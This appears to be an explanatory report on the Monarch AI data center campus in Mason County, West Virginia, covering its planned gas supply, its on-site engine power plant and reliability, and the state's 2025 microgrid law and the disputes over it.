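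Hope Gas's announcement does not give the line's capacity. A rough calculation from its diameter, length and likely pressure suggests that a 24-inch line could easily carry the first phase's gas but would probably not carry enough for all 8 GW. According to measuredai, the permit also covers a 30-inch line, which would carry considerably more. AIPCorp said in March that Monarch would receive gas through "multiple pipelines", but named only the Prosperity Line.

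### Where the gas would come from

Neither Nscale nor Hope Gas has publicly identified the source of gas for the Prosperity Line. measuredai infers that it will be Columbia Gas Transmission's Mountaineer XPress, the only high-capacity interstate pipeline that the DEP lists in both Putnam and Mason counties. The gas would also reach Monarch at 1,200 to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a pressure typical of long-distance pipelines and much higher than that of local distribution lines. This evidence makes the inference a good one but doesn't confirm the connection.

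Even if it is right, Monarch would still need space on the pipeline. Customers have reserved about 98% of the Mountaineer XPress, which leaves about 0.05 billion cubic feet a day, a seventh of what the first phase would need. Nscale could take over an existing customer's space, or buy gas from a producer that already has space and can deliver to Mason County. That may become easier if producers keep giving up their long-distance contracts.

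There is no public supply contract. Hope Gas says the gas will come from West Virginia and AIPCorp said it would come from the Marcellus shale, but neither named a producer, a price or a contract length. An ordinary gas plant can buy fuel day to day and shut down when gas is too expensive, while other plants keep its customers supplied. Monarch has no grid to fall back on, so it would need guaranteed rights to both gas and pipeline space. Relying on one interstate pipeline would also be risky. Marcellus Drilling News' *Marcellus Gas Fetches $1.59 While Florida Pays $3.96* (2026) reported that the Mountaineer XPress developed a leak in September 2026.

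### Why not coal?

The state has enough coal for a plant of this size too. By a rough estimate, a coal plant that met Monarch's first-phase demand would burn about 7 million tons a year, less than a tenth of what West Virginia mines. The Utah Geological Survey's *U.S. Recoverable Coal Reserves at Producing Mines by State, 1994-2024* lists 1.8 billion tons of recoverable reserves at the state's operating mines, enough for about 22 years at the 2024 rate of production. AIPCorp also said West Virginia law would let Monarch use any source of power.

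Even so, the developers chose gas, probably because gas plants are much quicker to build. Caterpillar makes gas engines in a factory and can deliver hundreds within a year. A coal plant needs large boilers, ash disposal and a way to bring in thousands of tons of coal a day, and it usually takes several years to build.

Coal is a small part of the state's other plans for new power, too. In August 2026, PJM's list of projects seeking to connect to its grid in West Virginia included six coal projects and thirteen gas projects. Some of the coal projects may be upgrades to existing plants.

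Data centers could create more demand for coal by using existing power plants. West Virginia's plants generated only about 38% of their maximum possible output in 2024, and most of their capacity is coal-fired. Tamarack would draw on the grid, so it could lead these plants to run more often, although some of its power would come from plants in other states.

### Fifty gigawatts by 2050

Morrisey wants West Virginia to have 50 GW of generating capacity by 2050. The state had 15.1 GW in 2024, according to EIA, so it would need to add about 35 GW. That is nearly 1.5 GW a year between now and 2050, or the equivalent of Monarch's first phase about every eighteen months.

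The projects in PJM's queue would not be enough. As of August 2026, developers had signed connection agreements for 2.8 GW in West Virginia, and PJM was studying another 14.8 GW. With these projects, Monarch's 8 GW, and the existing plants, the state would have about 41 GW. Even that total assumes that developers finish every project and no existing plant closes. Some of the projects are wind and solar, which produce much less over a year than their capacity suggests.

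West Virginia's existing customers will need far less than 50 GW. PJM expects the state's summer peak demand to grow by only 0.6% to 1.2% a year over the next decade. That forecast includes 238 MW of new demand from very large customers by 2035. It excludes Monarch, which will not use the grid, and predates the state's announcement of Tamarack. Most of the new plants would therefore have to serve data centers or export their power.

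West Virginia has plenty of gas for Monarch, and probably for several similar campuses, but the additional 35 GW would need far more. If it came entirely from gas engines like Monarch's, running around the clock, they would burn 6.8 billion cubic feet a day, or 80% of the state's dry gas output in 2024. More efficient plants would need less, and few plants run all the time, but the state would still have to produce considerably more gas or take much of it from existing customers in other states.

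### Storing the carbon dioxide

Monarch's first phase would burn 0.35 billion cubic feet of gas a day and produce about 7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. measuredai found no planned tonnage, schedule or operator for the underground carbon storage that Nscale says it is pursuing.

There is some evidence that the local rock can hold carbon dioxide. Between 2009 and 2011, American Electric Power tested storage at its Mountaineer coal plant, also in Mason County, by injecting about 37,000 metric tons into rock roughly a mile and a half underground. The company then shelved a larger version, partly because it had no assurance of recovering the cost from its customers. Monarch's first phase would produce as much carbon dioxide in two days as the company stored in the whole test, so the results do not show that the rock could take Monarch's emissions for decades.

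Capturing the carbon dioxide may be harder than storing it. Under the 2023 hydrogen plan, some of the captured carbon dioxide would have gone to greenhouses on the site, according to Battelle's *West Virginia Will Be Home To New Hydrogen Project* (2023). Making hydrogen from natural gas can produce a fairly concentrated stream of carbon dioxide at one plant. Engine exhaust is mostly nitrogen, with a small share of carbon dioxide, and at Monarch it would leave through about 240 groups of stacks. Nscale would have to collect all that exhaust and separate the carbon dioxide, which would take expensive equipment and a lot of energy. Switching from hydrogen to gas engines made the power plant simpler to build but carbon storage much less likely.

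## How would the campus make its own electricity?

Nscale plans to run the first phase of Monarch on 864 gas-burning piston engines. A few large turbines would use less fuel, but engines are quicker to obtain, and crews can start them in groups as each part of a building is ready. The plant would have enough spare engines that ordinary breakdowns should rarely matter. The greater danger is a failure that stops all the engines at once, such as a loss of gas, because nothing else on the site could replace them.

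### From the pipeline to the computers

Gas would arrive at 1,200 to 1,400 pounds per square inch, but the engines need it below 150. According to measuredai, three stations on the site would lower the pressure. Gas cools as it expands, and a pressure drop this large could chill it by about 70°F, enough to freeze valves and form icy deposits in the pipes. Six gas-fired heaters would therefore warm the gas before its pressure is lowered.

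The permit application specifies the Caterpillar G3520K, a 20-cylinder engine that works much like a car's. A spark ignites gas and air in each cylinder, and the pistons turn a shaft that drives a generator. Each engine produces 3,513 horsepower, which Ross noted is more than the engines on the largest towboats on that part of the Ohio River. The generator converts that mechanical power, about 2.6 megawatts (MW), into 2.5 MW of electricity.

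Most of the energy in the fuel becomes heat, which leaves through the exhaust and the engines' radiators. At peak demand the engines would give off about 2.6 GW of heat while producing 1.8 GW of electricity.

Each engine would have its own exhaust treatment, including selective catalytic reduction, in which a chemical such as ammonia reacts with nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. According to the application, this would cut nitrogen oxides by 98%. Another catalyst would remove 98% of the carbon monoxide and 95% of the formaldehyde. Even with this equipment, the plant would be a major source of hazardous air pollutants, according to the DEP review that Meadows described.

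The 72 engines for each wing would form a "power node" of eight halls with nine engines each. Four nodes would meet a building's peak demand of about 600 MW. The application's drawings show connections between neighboring nodes, which suggests they could share power.

The site would also have diesel engines. measuredai lists 48 large Caterpillar generators, 12 smaller Generac generators and six fire pumps. With the six gas heaters, that makes 72 auxiliary units, but Ross counted 120. The difference of 48 matches the number of large diesel generators, so Ross may have counted them twice, or measuredai may have missed a second set.

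These models typically produce about 4 MW and 1 MW per generator. If measuredai's list is right, the diesels could supply roughly 200 MW, or 11% of the site's peak demand. An ordinary data center usually has enough diesel generators to keep all its computers running. Monarch's diesels could probably run the controls, some pumps and the network, and help restart the gas engines, but most of the computers would have to shut down.

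### Why not use a few large turbines?

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas spins the turbine's blades. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust escapes with much of its heat. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to boil water and drive a steam turbine, which produces more electricity from the same fuel. Mountain State Clean Energy proposed a combined-cycle plant at Maidsville, West Virginia, with two gas turbines and a steam generator behind each, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Permit R14-0038*.

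The table compares the options. The heat rate for engines is the one used in the earlier fuel estimate. The other technical figures and the construction costs are rough values typical of recent US plants, not quotes for Monarch.

| | Gas engines | Simple-cycle turbines | Combined-cycle plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per kilowatt-hour | 8,400 Btu | 9,500 Btu | 6,400 Btu |
| Efficiency | 41% | 36% | 53% |
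| A year's fuel for 1.8 GW at $3.155 per million Btu | $420 million | $470 million | $320 million |
| Construction cost per kilowatt | $1,500–2,000 | $1,000–1,500 | $2,000–2,500 |
| Time from start to full power | Seconds to minutes | 10 to 30 minutes | One to several hours |

At the national benchmark gas price, engines would cost Nscale about $100 million more a year in fuel than a combined-cycle plant. At the mid-October Appalachian price, the difference would be about $33 million. The engines would also release about 30% more carbon dioxide. But opening earlier matters more to Nscale than the price of gas or the savings on fuel.

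Engines should allow the campus to open much earlier than a combined-cycle plant would. Manufacturers of large turbines have order backlogs of several years, and a combined-cycle plant takes a few more years to build. Caterpillar agreed to deliver Monarch's engines between eight and nineteen months after the order. Caterpillar (2026) expected the engines and batteries to be ready to supply power within months of delivery.

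The engines also suit a campus that opens in stages. An even delivery schedule would bring 72 engines a month, exactly enough for one wing. Nscale could test that wing's node and begin earning money from the wing while crews installed the next. With a large turbine, Nscale would have to wait for the whole machine, then run it well below its most efficient output until enough computers were ready.

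Small engines also reduce the cost of reserve capacity. Suppose four large units of 540 MW each replaced the 864 engines. Total capacity would be the same, but losing one unit would leave 1.62 GW, too little for the peak. If each unit were available 95% of the time, at least one would be out about 19% of the time. Adding two units would cut the risk of a shortage to about 0.2%, but Nscale would then have to buy 3.24 GW of capacity to supply 1.8 GW.

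The engines are flexible, but they need a lot of maintenance, including regular oil and spark plug changes and major overhauls after years of running. If each engine needed service every 2,000 running hours, crews at Monarch would service eight or nine every day of the year.

It is still not certain which engines AIPCorp ordered. Caterpillar's announcement names the G3516, a smaller model with 16 cylinders, but the later permit application specifies the G3520K. The order was also for 2 GW, which would be 800 engines of 2.5 MW, not 864. Caterpillar may have rounded the total, and the developers may have changed models after January. Caterpillar says the G3516 can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds, but the larger G3520K may be slower.

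### How batteries would smooth the load

During AI training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange results before starting the next step. The chips draw much more power while calculating than while waiting, and they all wait at about the same time, which causes the swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Demand can fall much further if a training run crashes or pauses to save its progress.

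Engines cannot follow such rapid changes, even if they can reach full power in seven seconds. At that rate, the 60 engines needed for one wing could add about 21 MW per second. If demand rose and fell four times a second, each rise would last only an eighth of a second, and the engines could add less than 3 MW in that time. They would slow down a little at each jump in demand and speed up at each drop, making the electricity's frequency unsteady. If the frequency strayed too far, safety equipment would disconnect the engines.

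Batteries can respond within a small fraction of a second. They would discharge when demand jumped and recharge when it fell, leaving the engines to supply something close to the average. This takes very little stored energy, since supplying 20 MW for an eighth of a second uses about 0.7 kilowatt-hours, roughly what a household refrigerator uses in half a day. But the batteries must deliver a lot of power at once, and would go through more than 300,000 of these small cycles a day.

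Batteries could also keep the computers running while spare engines start. That takes far more energy. Running the whole site at peak demand for ten minutes would use 300 megawatt-hours. According to Cleanview, the developers have not specified the batteries' capacity, so it is unclear whether the batteries could power the site for seconds or minutes.

Operators can also smooth demand by giving the chips useless calculations while they wait. This wastes electricity, so batteries are usually better.

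### How many engines can fail?

At peak demand the site needs 720 of its 864 engines, so 144 can be out of service at once. If each engine is available 95% of the time and a breakdown in one has no effect on the others, an average of 43 would be out for repair or maintenance, and the number would usually stay between about 30 and 56. A shortage would require at least 145 to be out at once, and the chance of that would be practically zero.

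The result depends on whether the nodes can share power. If they cannot, each wing relies on its own 72 engines and can spare only 12. The table gives the chance of a shortage at any given moment of peak demand.

| Availability of each engine | Average number out, whole site | Shortage if all engines share the load | Shortage in one wing if it relies on its own engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 43 | Practically zero | About 1 in 19,000 |
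| 90% | 86 | Less than 1 in a billion | About 1 in 40 |

If each engine were available 90% of the time and the nodes could not share power, at least one of the twelve wings would have roughly a one-in-four chance of being short. The connections between nodes may therefore matter as much as the number of spare engines. A shortage need not cause a blackout, because one engine supplies less than 2% of a wing's demand and operators could make up for its loss by slowing the chips slightly.

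These figures are reassuring only if the engines break down independently. All 864 engines would burn gas from the same pipeline, so if the gas stopped, the spares would stop too. By a rough calculation, the gas already in the 30-mile Prosperity Line could run the plant for about two hours if the supply failed at the far end, which would be long enough to save the computers' work and shut down in an orderly way. A break in the line near the plant could leave much less time.

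A control fault could take effect faster. Engines that share power have to run at the same frequency, so a disturbance in one node can reach the others. If a software error or a badly set safety device disconnected some engines, the rest would suddenly have to carry more load, and some might disconnect too. The connections that protect against a shortage in one wing could therefore help a fault spread across the site. Good controls can isolate the faulty node, but they have to do it within a fraction of a second.

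Using one model of engine simplifies training and spare parts but has a similar drawback, because the same defective part could affect hundreds of engines. The engines would also arrive within a year of each other, so many could need overhauls at about the same time unless Nscale staggered their running hours.

If a shared fault stopped the whole plant for eight hours once every ten years, the site would be without power about one hour in 11,000. That would be a good record, but such an outage would still be more than 100,000 times as likely as a shortage from independent breakdowns at 90% availability. More engines would not prevent it. A second gas pipeline, fuel stored on site or a grid connection would help much more.

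### What the site gives up by staying off the grid

A grid connection would give Monarch backup from plants that use other fuels. It would also keep the frequency steadier, because the heavy spinning machinery in hundreds of power stations resists sudden changes. After a complete shutdown, Monarch could restart using power from the grid instead of relying on its own diesels and batteries.

Without a connection, Nscale also cannot earn anything from its spare engines, or buy power when that would be cheaper than running them.

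Nscale could get some of these benefits from a connection smaller than the full 1.8 GW. A 200 MW connection could add roughly as much emergency power as the diesels provide, and the utility might be able to supply it sooner than the full connection. It would still require a utility study, and it would not keep most of the computers running.

### Reaching 8 GW

If Nscale used the same engines for the full campus, it would need 3,200 of them, or 2,336 more than in the first phase. At 72 a month, Caterpillar would take about 32 months to deliver the rest. Deliveries would have to begin by about spring 2029 to finish by the end of 2031. Crews would then need time to install the last engines. AIPCorp's agreement with Caterpillar includes planning for later phases, but the purchase order covers only the first 2 GW.

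In April, Nscale's Daniel Shapiro told Ross that 6.7 GW of the eventual 8 GW would go to computing and AI. That is almost certainly too high for computing capacity as Nscale sells it, because Shapiro also said cooling takes about 30% of a data center's electricity. The full campus's estimated peak demand is also 6.7 GW, and subtracting cooling from it would leave only about 5 GW of computing capacity.

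Land could be a tighter limit than engine supply. The first phase puts 2.16 GW on about 1,100 acres. The remaining land, about 1,150 acres, would have to hold another 5.84 GW, or 2.6 times as much per acre. Some of the first phase's land may be available for later buildings, but Nscale would probably still have to build the later phases more densely.

That would be a good reason to use large turbines later. About five combined-cycle plants of 1.2 GW each could supply the additional capacity with less fuel, though Nscale would need more units as reserves. If it ordered turbines soon, they might arrive in time for 2031. The turbines would then carry the steady load, and the engines would handle changes and breakdowns.

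The campus could also use fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Aligned Data Centers plans to use them for a 2 GW campus on the site of a former coal plant in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells for 2 GW Shippingport Data* (2026). Pennsylvania's environmental regulator planned to approve the air permit, but the project was still at the public hearing stage on December 3, according to Jad's *As residents worry about emissions, proposed Shippingport data center seeks air quality* (2026). The project therefore provides no operating experience at this scale yet.

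### Do plants like this already exist?

Gas engines are a proven technology, but no operating engine plant appears to be close to Monarch's planned size. The IPP3 plant in Jordan was the world's largest of its kind when it opened in the mid-2010s, with 38 engines and 573 MW of capacity. Monarch's first phase would have nearly four times the capacity and about 23 times as many engines. IPP3 also feeds a national grid, so other power stations can supply power when it has a problem.

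Data centers have used engines on a smaller scale. Microsoft sought permission to add 30 gas engines of 3.2 MW each at its data center in Cheyenne, Wyoming, according to the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Public Notices*. Their combined 96 MW is a little over half of one Monarch node. Other developers have chosen turbines. A computing center in South Carolina applied to generate additional power with 11 of them, according to *June 25 Public Hearing for Proposed Valara Air Permit* (2026), a presentation by the state's environmental agency.

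Some proposals are as large as Monarch or larger. In West Virginia, Fundamental Data wants to build Ridgeline, a 5 GW complex with gas and solar power (Patel, 2026, *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia Clears*). Ridgeline is also still a proposal, so Nscale cannot learn from its operation.

The closest comparison in size may be Aluminium Bahrain's smelter, which runs on more than 3 GW of the company's own gas-fired capacity. It shows that one industrial customer can operate a private power system larger than Monarch's first phase. But the smelter uses large turbines and has a link to the national grid. A smelter's demand is also nearly constant, while Monarch's engines and batteries would have to handle a load that changes several times a second.

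## What does West Virginia's 2025 microgrid law allow?

West Virginia's 2025 microgrid law, House Bill 2014, lets developers build private power plants for large data centers without approval from the PSC or the county. The plants can burn any fuel but still need environmental permits. Monarch got its certification by August 2023, under a program for renewable power. The 2025 law kept that certification valid and dropped the renewable requirement, so the campus can run on natural gas.

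### The 2022 program

Businesses in West Virginia generally have to buy their electricity from a regulated utility. In 2022 the legislature made an exception through Senate Bill 4001. The state could certify up to two districts where private generators supplied renewable power to industrial customers, according to *West Virginia expands microgrid access for high impact data centers*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The generators were largely exempt from Public Service Commission (PSC) regulation and could sell power on the wholesale market.

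Each district had to be on former coal-mining land or on land that the state had sold or leased. The old state nursery may have helped the Mason County site qualify. Only new electricity users could join a district. If existing factories could have left their utilities, the remaining customers would have had to pay a larger share of the cost of power plants and lines.

### What House Bill 2014 changed

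House Bill 2014, also called the Power Generation and Consumption Act, took effect on July 11, 2025, according to The Intelligencer's *Site Certification Rules Released for West Virginia's New Data Center/Microgrid Law* (2025). It renamed the program, opened it to data centers and removed several old limits.

| | 2022 program | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Renewable | Any |
| Number of districts | Two | Two, plus any number that supply mainly high-impact data centers |
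| Largest size | 2,250 acres | 2,250 acres |
| Land | Former coal mines, or land sold or leased by the state | Any |
| Sales to the wholesale market | Allowed | Up to 10% of the electricity generated |

The Senate considered several amendments before passing the bill 32 to 1, according to *Senate amends, passes microgrid/data center bill* (Adams, 2025). Some summaries give figures that don't match the final law. Hogan Lovells, for example, says an additional district must supply 60% of its power to data centers, but the current code, the West Virginia Legislature's *Certified Microgrid Development Program*, requires more than 70%. The remaining power can go to other businesses in the district or, up to the 10% cap, to the wholesale market.

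The cap keeps developers from using the exemptions to build ordinary power plants. It applies to the electricity generated, not to the size of the connection. For example, if Monarch's first phase used 1.8 GW around the clock, its engines could produce 2.0 GW and export 0.2 GW. Those exports would use a little over half of the plant's spare capacity.

Existing power plants may also be able to become microgrids under the program. Under the state's proposed certification rule, contained in the West Virginia Department of Economic Development's *Notice of Public Comment Period* (2025), a plant that now sells to the wholesale market would first have to exit any contract that commits more than 10% of its output to that market. Converting a plant could be quicker than building a new one, but it would take electricity away from the grid's other customers.

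### Who decides, and how quickly?

The state's Secretary of Commerce certifies microgrid districts and high-impact data centers separately. Certification as a microgrid district covers an area and its power supply. Certification as a high-impact data center covers the data center itself, which may get its power from an ordinary utility. The first high-impact designation in the state went to a campus that the developer Penzance planned in Berkeley County, according to the Clay County Free Press.

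To certify a district, the secretary must find that it would have a significant positive effect on the state's economy and that certification is necessary to attract at least two businesses. The code sets no minimum for jobs or investment. A district's land must be "nearly contiguous", which the proposed rule defined as parcels no more than a mile apart.

A high-impact data center must reserve at least 90 megawatts of power for its computers and their supporting equipment (its critical IT load). It must also have opened on or after July 1, 2025. Monarch's first phase would be about fifteen times the minimum size.

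A developer normally has to negotiate with the local utility for at least 120 days before applying for a district. The law waives this requirement for districts that will generate 300 megawatts or more, or that will have no connection to the utility once construction is complete. The largest projects, whose business could matter most to a utility, can therefore skip the negotiation.

Under the proposed rule, the secretary would have two months to decide on a district and 14 days for a data center. The secretary would have to approve an application if refusing it would be "unreasonable", and would have to explain any refusal but not an approval.

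The proposed rule also limited applications to five double-spaced pages, in which the developer of a district had to cover its location, cost, financing, schedule, generating equipment and expected demand, among other things. That is enough room to outline a project like Monarch, but not to include much of the engineering or financial detail. The secretary could ask for more information and consult the PSC or the DEP, but did not have to do either.

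### What the law removes

In a certified district, the exemption from PSC oversight covers rates, service complaints, and the certificate of need for a new plant.

The loss of rate regulation should not matter much at Monarch. The PSC regulates rates mainly to protect customers who have no choice of supplier, and a company like Anthropic can negotiate its own contract. The loss of the certificate requirement matters more to the neighbors, because a PSC case would have let them question the plant's need and location in a public proceeding.

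The law also takes away most of the county's power over the site. Local zoning, noise, lighting and land-use rules do not apply to a certified district or data center, according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Authority to assist certified microgrid district projects*. Counties and cities cannot require a building permit, inspect the construction, or pass new rules that limit a project "in any way". The law calls for a uniform approach across the state and overrides some cities' home-rule powers.

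Mason County therefore could not limit the noise from Monarch's 864 engines by ordinance. In August 2026 the West Virginia Department of Commerce proposed an advisory council to develop statewide standards for noise and for the distance between data centers and homes. The council can only make recommendations, so for now the law has removed local noise limits without setting a state limit.

### What still applies

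House Bill 2014 leaves a good deal of other law in force:

- Environmental law applies in full, including the requirements for air and wastewater permits. Companies that use large amounts of water must report their withdrawals to the DEP.
- Developers must follow the State Building Code, although the law does not say who will check their work in place of local inspectors.
- Developers and their tenants still owe local taxes and service fees, although the law changes how the state values a high-impact data center and who receives the property tax.
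- Certified projects must pay the cost of the water, sewer and other utility services they use.

The Department of Commerce correctly says that certification does not exempt a project from any applicable federal, state or local law, but the 2025 law makes most local land-use rules inapplicable.

Environmental permits are thus the main approvals that Monarch still needs from the state. They can limit pollution, but they are a poor substitute for zoning. An air permit covers stack emissions, so a plant can meet its terms and still be loud or spoil the view. The law also allows the DEP to support certified projects while it decides on their permits, though this provision doesn't relax any pollution standard.

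The companion law, House Bill 2002, aims to make permitting simpler and faster, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Turning Mountains into Microgrids*. Governor Patrick Morrisey calls it the "one-stop shop" law. House Bill 2014 removes some approvals altogether, and House Bill 2002 speeds up the rest. House Bill 2014 also created a "Data Economy Liaison" in the Department of Commerce to help developers find sites and get permits.

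In 2026, the legislature passed House Bill 5168, which requires certified projects to pay county service fees, including those for ambulances. Previously, they had to pay only municipal service fees, according to the West Virginia Daily News. A project does not have to pay both a city and a county for fire protection. The change should help Mason County, because Monarch appears to be outside any city and might otherwise have owed no fees for emergency services.

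### The fight over secrecy

The law makes a developer's application for a microgrid district confidential. The November 2025 rule extended that confidentiality to applications for high-impact data centers. The secretary must give the governor and legislature a list of certified data centers with identifying details removed, according to Tony's *WV lawmakers advance controversial rule deeming data center proposals controversial*.

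The state received more than 930 public comments on the rule. Many objected to the law itself, which the Department of Commerce could not change, but the department added some protections for neighbors. Developers must now say whether a project would place an "inordinate burden" on nearby property, and how they would offset it. The secretary must consider how close the project is to homes, schools, churches and historic sites. The secretary can also check the developer's claims independently, according to Coyne in *WV lawmakers approve changes to microgrid, data center rules*.

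These changes depend heavily on the developer's honesty. The developer decides what counts as a burden, and the people who would bear it may not know that the project exists. When a legislative committee reviewed the rule in January 2026, Delegate Kayla Young, a Democrat from Kanawha County, pointed out that residents cannot use their right to appeal if they don't know a decision has been made.

Young proposed that the department publish a redacted version of each application. Nicholas Preservati, the department's deputy secretary, opposed this because officials would decide what a company could keep secret, and companies might then hold back information the department needed. He said developers already avoid revealing which turbines they want, in case competitors buy them first. The committee rejected Young's amendment.

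Preservati's turbine example is a good reason to redact a list of equipment, but not to keep a project's location secret. Once a developer controls the land, publishing a map would do much less harm to its business and would tell neighbors what they most need to know. Preservati also argued that projects would still need permits. Those applications become public, but the state may already have certified the project by the time residents learn of it. Even then, developers can keep parts of an air permit application confidential, as the Fidelis affiliate did in Mason County.

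The next dispute was over water. In February the House rejected two amendments to House Bill 4983, which authorizes the rule. One, from Delegate Evan Hansen and the other Democrats, would have required a study of a data center's effect on water before the center opened, according to Schulz (2026), in *House Approves Data Center Rules*. The other, from two Republicans, would have limited groundwater use and created a 500-foot buffer zone around each project.

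The Senate then added a milder provision. The West Virginia Legislature's *House Bill 4983* (2026) inserts "or access of water" into the rule, so developers must consider water when they describe the burdens a project could cause. Coyne (2026) reported in *WV Senate passes data center rules with new language* that Senator Rupie Phillips, a Republican from Logan County, objected that this could affect other industries but did not explain how. The rule covers only data centers and their microgrids, so it is hard to see how it could. The House accepted the change on March 13, and the rule took effect that day.

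### Arguments over the law itself

The Department of Commerce argues that House Bill 2014 increased public control over data centers. It says that more than 50 of the state's 55 counties previously had no way to approve, reject or regulate a very large data center, and that the state can now turn down speculative or unsuitable projects.

This argument is only partly convincing. A county without zoning in 2025 could still have adopted some later, and the law prevents it from applying those rules to a certified project. If the state rejects a project, the developer loses the law's exemptions, but nothing in the microgrid or preemption sections stops it from building without certification, using power from a utility and following local rules. The state therefore gained control mainly over developers who want those exemptions.

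Some critics accepted the microgrid provisions but not the rest. WV MetroNews (2025) quoted Tenney, a local official, who asked whether projects that needed their own power also needed new rules on taxes and local regulation. Tenney noted that developers were already planning data centers in the state without the law, and that some counties had spent months or years trying to attract them. In 2026, Delegate Laura Kimble, a Republican from Harrison County, similarly criticized the certification rule as "centralized planning" by the Department of Commerce.

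The case for some state control is reasonable, because a large data center can bring money and jobs to a whole region, and a single county could block it over local concerns. Different rules in every county would also make it harder for developers to compare sites. But when the legislature removed local limits on noise and distance from homes, it could have set statewide ones instead of leaving those questions for later.

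Legislators also disagreed about electricity bills. The law says that a utility's customers outside a microgrid district cannot bear any of the costs of the plants and lines that serve it. But John Scalzo, an executive of the utility Appalachian Power, told lawmakers in 2025 that the legislation would not guarantee protection from higher rates.

The law's wording partly supports this warning. It covers the cost of equipment that serves a district, but a data center could raise bills in other ways. For example, if an existing power plant left the wholesale market to supply a data center, the price of the remaining power could rise. The rule also applies only to microgrid districts, so it would not cover a project like Tamarack that plans to use the grid. In August 2026 the Department of Commerce said it would require all certified projects to follow President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge,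 under which developers pay for the power and grid equipment they need. That would fill some of the gap, but a later administration could change a department policy more easily than a law.

Delegate Marty Gearheart pointed out that off-grid data centers also affect bills because they do not share the grid's fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. If a data center bought another 5 billion kilowatt-hours without requiring any new equipment, that charge would fall to about 6.7 cents, whereas a data center with its own power plant would leave it at 10 cents.

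But a customer of Monarch's size would almost certainly require new equipment. If that cost the utility in the example another $500 million a year, the average would go back up to 10 cents and the saving would disappear. Any higher cost would raise other customers' bills unless the data center paid the difference. Keeping Monarch off the grid therefore protects other customers from a serious risk of higher bills, but also gives up possible savings for them. This seems sensible for a very large project on a tight schedule, but less so for a smaller one that the grid could serve with existing equipment.

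Delegate Gearheart supported at least part of the program, voting for the final certification rule in March 2026, according to the roll call in the West Virginia House of Delegates' *Authorizing the Department of Commerce to promulgate a legislative rule* (2026).

### Why Monarch is "grandfathered"

AIPCorp has called Monarch "grandfathered", meaning that the campus keeps a legal status it gained under the older law. When Fidelis announced its hydrogen project on August 16, 2023, the state described the site as one of its two "high impact industrial business districts". *Gov. Justice announces Fidelis New Energy to build hydrogen project* (West Virginia Governor's Office, 2023) cites the same code section that now governs microgrids. The site must have been certified between the program's creation in 2022 and that announcement, but the exact date is unclear.

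House Bill 2014 does not cancel the certification of districts certified by January 1, 2024, and it exempts them from several of its new requirements.

| Requirement | New district | Monarch |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a confidential application with financial and engineering details | Yes | Exempt |
| Serve only new users of electricity, as the 2025 law defines them | Yes | Exempt |
| Pay ordinary property tax on the power plant, with no negotiated substitute | Yes | Exempt |
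| Keep project costs off the bills of outside customers | Yes | Yes |
| Limit wholesale sales to 10% of generation | Yes | Disputed |

The last row is uncertain because the law and the proposed rule conflict. The law does not list the 10% cap among the requirements that older districts can ignore, but the rule proposed in November 2025 would exempt them from it. A state agency normally cannot waive a requirement set by the legislature, so it is safer to assume that the cap applies to Monarch. The cap would matter only if Nscale connected the campus to the grid. Without the cap, Nscale could sell much more power to the grid while it waited for customers to fill the other two buildings.

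The old certification probably helped Monarch mainly by saving time, since AIPCorp did not have to apply for a district or wait for the state to write its rules. When AIPCorp ordered the engines in January 2026, Daniel Shapiro said the "existing microgrid designation" would help bring power online quickly, according to Adams in *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands of Fidelis Mason County*. The legislature approved the final certification rule six weeks later.

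Monarch still needed the 2025 law because the original program was for renewable power, and a plant burning ordinary natural gas would not have qualified. Older districts are exempt only from the new requirements, so Monarch can still use the new permission to burn any fuel. The ban on local zoning and noise rules also applies to every certified district, regardless of when the state certified it.

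Morrisey signed House Bill 2014 in Point Pleasant, near the Monarch site. The West Virginia Governor's Office's *Governor Patrick Morrisey Signs Power Generation and Consumption and One Stop Shop* described the campus as the kind of project the law was meant to attract. In March 2026 the governor credited the law for Nscale's investment. That is fair with regard to the fuel, but the developers had chosen Mason County almost two years before the law passed. House Speaker Roger Hanshaw called Monarch the first state-certified power grid in the country designed specifically for AI, but when the state certified it, the plan was for a hydrogen complex that would also supply greenhouses, transportation and steelmaking.

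Monarch has changed greatly since the state certified it as a microgrid, but it still has that approval because the law does not require the state to review a certification when a district's fuel, size or owner changes.

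## Why build in West Virginia rather than elsewhere?

Fidelis and Nscale came to Mason County for different reasons. Fidelis had picked the site by August 2023 for a hydrogen project that depended on storing carbon dioxide underground. Nscale bought the campus in 2026 because it came with land, a state certification, an engine order and a pipeline plan, which were expected to provide power years before a new grid connection could. The 2025 microgrid law made the site more valuable by letting it run on natural gas. But companies plan similar plants in at least 21 other states, and Texas, which has the most, has no equivalent law.

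### Why Fidelis chose the site

In 2023 Fidelis needed somewhere to store about 10 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Daniel Shapiro, then its chief executive, praised West Virginia's geology and its new carbon storage laws, according to the West Virginia Governor's Office. The state had agreed to give Fidelis exclusive storage rights in certain areas, and a state incentive package would help with the geological studies needed for permits. Pete Hollis, who ran the company's carbon storage business, called the state a "natural choice" because of its energy and chemical industries.

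Federal money mattered at least as much. Shapiro said the project "would not be possible" without Senator Joe Manchin's leadership on tax credits for clean hydrogen and carbon storage, according to H2Tech's *Fidelis New Energy selects West Virginia for lifecycle carbon-neutral H2 project* (2023). Developers could claim those credits in any state, so the credits explain the choice of hydrogen better than the choice of West Virginia. The region's one federal advantage was a planned Appalachian hydrogen hub, which Fidelis had joined.

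Fidelis also had James Hoyer, a retired general and a vice president of West Virginia University, on its advisory board. Shapiro said Hoyer had argued for West Virginia and introduced the company to many of the people who made the deal possible. His support may help explain why Fidelis chose Mason County rather than a similar site on the Ohio side of the river.

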